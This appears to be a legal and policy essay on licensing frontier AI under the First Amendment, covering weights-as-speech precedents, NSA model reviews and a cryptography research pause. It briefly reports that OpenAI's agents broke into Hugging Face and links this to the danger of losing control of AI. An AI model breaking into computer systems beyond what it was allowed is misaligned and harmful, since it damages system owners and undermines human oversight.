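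NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) defends the order for nearly the opposite reason, that it builds what a mandatory system would need. A government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous is a better basis for review than a count of operations. The point is fair, but the test covers only cyber abilities, and its secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good it is.

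Most of the critics accept that the government should have some power. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute, through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Rasser (2026) also looks for a middle course in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

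Ball would rely more on private auditors working under government supervision. In his plan, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, elected officials decide how safe AI must be, and technical bodies work out how to measure that. The auditors would start from the safety plans developers already publish and from the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A draft bill in the House takes a similar approach. Companies might shop for lenient auditors, so the effectiveness of this approach would depend heavily on how closely the government supervised the auditors.

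An independent federal commission is the traditional way to keep such decisions out of politics, but the Supreme Court made that much harder in June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held, six to three, that the president may remove the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Ben Rossen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concludes that Congress could create a commission to license training runs but could not stop the president from firing its leaders at will.

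## Whether requiring permission for AI models would be censorship

A commission that licensed AI models would eventually refuse one, and the company would probably call the refusal censorship. A drug maker could hardly make that complaint, but an AI company has a better argument, because keeping a model off the market also keeps its essays and answers from people who want to read them.

The strength of that argument depends on what the rule stops a developer from doing, which could be publishing its training code, running that code, sharing the weights, letting people use the model, or announcing its researchers' findings. No court seems to have decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights, and the nearest precedents concern ordinary software.

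### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

In the 1990s, Americans needed a license to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to share it. The State Department refused permission for the source code and for the academic paper describing it.

Source code is a program written in a language that programmers can read. Software converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. When Bernstein sued, the district court held that his paper and his source code were both speech, and it thought object code was too. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed about the source code, reasoning that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel rejected the government's argument that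 it was only controlling what the software could do, but expressly left open whether object code is speech.

Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the panel's opinion binds no one. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. Before those judges could rule, the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his work. Rozenshtein thinks the case supported only the point that speech does not lose its protection just because someone wrote it in code, though programmers often remember it as establishing the much broader claim that code is speech.

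*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

The law professor Orin Kerr objected that, by this reasoning, everything is speech about itself. For example, handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, and robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery.

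In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly speech. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did and burdened expression only incidentally.

Later courts have mostly reasoned as the Second Circuit did. In the cases Mark and Scher cite, which concern nuclear reactor software and computer files for making guns, the judges disagreed about whether software is speech but upheld the restrictions because of what the software could do. A court could therefore accept a developer's argument, based on *Junger*, that its code is speech and still uphold a restriction on it.

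### Training code and the training run

Training code has the best claim to protection under these cases. People write it, usually in the readable language Python, discuss it with colleagues, and teach it to students. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects it, though perhaps less strongly when a company owns it than when it is an academic project like Bernstein's.

A license to train would not restrict this speech. Anyone could write, publish and argue about the code, but would need permission to run it on enough computers to pass the legal threshold. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, which would make a training license like a building permit. They say a skyscraper's plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers, but its foundations and elevator shafts express nothing.

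In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that training involves much more expression than this suggests. Developers decide what a model will learn from and how much weight to give each kind of material. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is expressive activity. Paradis sees no reason the principle should stop applying when the compilation becomes a language model. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of these models should face strict scrutiny.

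There is some historical precedent for protecting the tools used for speech as well as the words. The Star Chamber controlled who could run a printing press, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Chips are at least as necessary to an AI developer as ink is to a newspaper.

But the Court objected to the Minnesota tax largely because it singled out the press. A computing threshold would apply equally to a model that predicts the weather, and developers could still choose their own data. The threshold would be much harder to defend if the license depended on those choices. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that the First Amendment is an obstacle to regulating the contents of documents that set out a model's values. If an agency refused to approve a training run because the data leaned left, it would be censoring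 content as the bishop's chaplain did.

### Weights

Weights look more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein argues that people do not use them to communicate with each other. They are billions of numbers that direct a computer's response to an input, and even a skilled engineer could not understand a model by reading them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which he wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, adds that no human writes the weights, because an automated process produces them. The three apply the test from the case of the student's flag and argue that a developer who posts weights is not conveying a particular message, and that anyone who opened the file would be unlikely to understand one.

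Paradis replies that nearly all electronic speech is unreadable in its raw form, including the marks on a CD and the pulses in a fiber-optic cable. Speech doesn't need a definite meaning either, since the First Amendment protects a song's music as fully as its lyrics. He also argues that a model represents the world from a point of view, so one trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Chinese government evidently agrees, because it audits both the training data and the answers for their politics.

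Rozenshtein, like Mark and Scher, would protect the code that people write more than the weights. Paradis reverses this usual ranking and would protect weights more than algorithms, because weights are data made out of speech, while algorithms are mostly instructions.

The comparison to a CD is a good argument that speech need not be readable by eye, but a weaker one that a model's weights express somebody's message. A CD player plays the song the musicians recorded, while a model can produce text that nobody wrote, in reply to a question its developer never saw. Paradis concedes that a model is far more abstract than a recording, but does not see why that should matter under existing law.

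The model's point of view also matters less if the government is worried about what the model can do. Officials would give the Fox model and the MSNBC model the same test of hacking ability, and they could refuse to approve either one without knowing which it was.

Rozenshtein's position is weakest on users' rights. He accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not speech, because people have a right to play it. A ban on distributing weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He answered in 2024 that most users reach models through a company's service and don't need the weights. That is less true now. Vagle (2026) reports in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that models with published weights are surging in popularity.

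### Outputs and the people who read them

The Lawfare article argues that a chatbot's answers are not any person's message. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing. It can also name Paul as the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI would disagree. The First Amendment gives tools for expression some protection, but less than it gives speech. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would treat such a model as one of these tools and would therefore usually apply intermediate scrutiny.

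They were defending SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against their use. A developer that could do neither would have had to shelve the model. The article compares this requirement to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But the three authors accept that courts should strike down a law against AI criticizing the government, or safety standards that officials deliberately made impossible to meet.

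Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues from the reader's interests instead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the addressee's right to read it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. It reasoned that booksellers would respond by stocking fewer books, which would deprive the public of lawful ones too. Barthold argues that pressure on AI companies would deprive the public in the same way.

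In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), another of Barthold's examples, the Court struck down a Texas requirement that organizers get a license before asking workers to join a union. It did so partly because of the workers' right to hear the speaker. Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and design a model's safeguards, much as an editor does when choosing articles.

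These cases make it hard to argue that an answer loses all protection because no person composed it, but they do not give readers a right to every model. Frontier models now do much more than answer questions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they sent commands to computers, not to readers. Licensing that tested models for the ability to break into computers would leave people free to read anything, including the output of every model that passed.

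A test for dangerous answers is harder to defend. An evaluator who asks how to make a pathogen more contagious and reads the reply is judging the model by the content of its reply. Mark and Scher think a court might well apply strict scrutiny to such a test. They also acknowledge that training a model to pass could unintentionally change its answers on other subjects, including politics.

Mark and Scher believe a narrow test could survive strict scrutiny. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court allowed a restriction on teaching terrorist groups and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expected judges to accept the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons more readily than the danger of losing control of an AI system, which might have seemed too abstract in 2025. The Hugging Face attack has since made that danger more concrete, though the break-in was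 far from a catastrophe.

### What judges have decided so far

The best-known ruling on outputs came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Barthold thinks the judge was plainly wrong. The case settled, so it will not produce an appellate ruling.

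In late August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in a First Amendment case against the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. The judge found no credible threat behind the designation and held that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism during contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, sees the decision as a warning about flimsy allegations of security threats. The ruling did not concern model weights or outputs, but it protects what a company says about the government, which would matter to any developer that needed the government's permission.

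A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could come closer to addressing the question of outputs. In July xAI challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which alters pictures to make the people in them appear undressed. The technology blog Techdirt, which disapproves of such apps, called the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional.

### Approval for release, with safeguards

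Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably allow the government to require approval before a developer releases weights or offers access to a model. They call such a requirement an administrative prior restraint. If it restricts speech, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify a refusal, much as with film censorship under *Freedman*. They go too far in adding that a content-neutral scheme can do without these safeguards, because *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* still requires adequate standards and effective judicial review.

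The approval system they describe also has a problem with the burden of proof, because the developer has to show that its model is safe. Congress could instead require the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, and require the agency to prove from them that the model is dangerous. This system would be weaker, because the agency would have to approve a model whose safety was unknown.

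Deadlines raise a similar difficulty. When a film board runs out of time, the worst result is usually that people see a film it would have banned. But if a developer may publish a model's weights once an AI agency's deadline passes, nobody can recall them after they are published. The agency could go to court before the deadline, as *Freedman* requires of a censor, but a judge would need technical help quickly.

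Vagle accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway, without waiting for courts to settle the question. This is probably the most practical idea in the debate. A licensing law with such protections would be more likely to survive if judges later decided that weights are speech. If they decided the opposite, developers would still have some defense against an official with a grudge. The government would lose some speed and secrecy, since it would have to explain its refusals to a judge.

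Current practice is far from this. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's general approach is smart. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check, and a developer can hardly appeal under an unpublished standard.

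### Findings and the cryptography pause

Mark and Scher are much less confident about restricting research findings. One proposal is to classify AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons research, some of which is secret from the moment someone produces it. Mark and Scher say that enforcing this against people who want to publish would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. They find no clear precedent for a speculative danger meeting that standard, even the danger of human extinction.

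Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, during tests of models they had not yet released, that certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends have flaws. On December 3, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

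Accounts of the companies' response differ. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Reuters reported on December 6 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not mention a pause. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

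A company may keep its discoveries to itself, including at an official's request. The First Amendment becomes relevant if officials back the request with threats. A developer that depends on the NSA's goodwill to release its next model might feel threatened even if nobody made a threat.

If a company decided to publish and the government sought an injunction, the government would have the most trouble proving that the danger was immediate. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and three federal bodies, including the NSA, said on December 2 that there was no immediate and widespread threat. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA, in its own notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat".

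A judge who reasoned as Warren did about the hydrogen bomb article might grant the injunction anyway, because the court could lift it later but could not undo publication. The injunction might be fairly short. Both companies plan to move their own systems to safer encryption by the first half of 2027, and the findings will become less dangerous as everyone else does the same.

A binding order to stop the research itself would be harder to justify. Unlike a virus, which can escape from a laboratory, a mathematical weakness does harm only if someone learns of it and uses it. Under McDonald's test, an order to stop looking for such weaknesses would be a law against information, because the government would have little to fear if the discoverer never told anyone.

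Ram would presume such an order invalid, except perhaps when it covers knowledge that could only do harm. These findings have already done some good. VandeHei reports that they led the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies expected.

The NSA is considering rules that would go well beyond a request. The rules would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency would also see significant findings first, Faisal reports.

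Compulsory clearances for privately funded work would be licenses to do mathematics. They would also strengthen the government's position in court, because people who accept clearances normally promise to keep secrets. Under these rules, a researcher at an AI company could need permission even to look for a way to break an encryption method, whereas Bernstein needed permission to publish one.

### Hamburger's premises applied to AI

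Hamburger's case against review boards rests on six premises, which the table applies to two possible rules. One is a federal statute that would require a license to train any model above a computing threshold, and under which a license could be refused only for dangerous capabilities. The other is a binding version of the clearance requirement for cryptography.

| Premise | License to train | Clearance for cryptography research |
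|---|---|---|
| The Constitution absolutely bars licensing verbal speech or the press | Applies only if training is speech or the press | Applies at least to writing and sharing proofs, though courts recognize no absolute bar |
| The rule is licensing | True | True |
| The rule targets speech or the press | Mostly false | Largely true |
| The government imposes it through grant conditions and tort law | Not needed, because the statute binds directly | Not needed if the rule binds directly |
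| The possible injuries do not justify it | Doubtful, because they could be catastrophic | Disputed |
| It seriously injures researchers | Plausible, but unmeasured | Likely for those without clearance |

The case against a training license fails mainly because Hamburger's absolute bar protects only verbal speech and the press, and training is not verbal speech. Training data contain many words, but a training run is a computation that produces numerical weights, and nobody is addressing anybody during it.

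A developer could make a better argument that a model is a kind of press, since it produces text for millions of readers. The comparison is partly fair, but when the Crown licensed presses in 1637, it did so to control what people read. Requiring permission for a model can also address the risk that the model itself will do harm, such as breaking into computer systems, which was not a concern with presses.

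The claim that the rule targets expression also fails if the statute regulates only models' capabilities. Hamburger objected to the Common Rule because a sociologist needed approval to ask a nurse questions that a worried daughter could ask freely. A computing threshold covers a bank, a university and a film studio alike, whether or not they hope to publish anything. The claim would be much stronger if the agency could refuse a license because a model might spread misinformation or offend people. Even a test that scores written answers about pathogens partly regulates content, although for a reason most judges would accept.

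One of Hamburger's objections applies even if training is pure conduct. He thinks people who have to ask the government for permission become less willing to hold it to account. In 2026 a judge found that the Defense Department had punished Anthropic for criticizing the administration, and that year the company also had to satisfy the Commerce Department before it could put Fable 5 back on sale. A company that expects to need a license next month might decide not to criticize the government.
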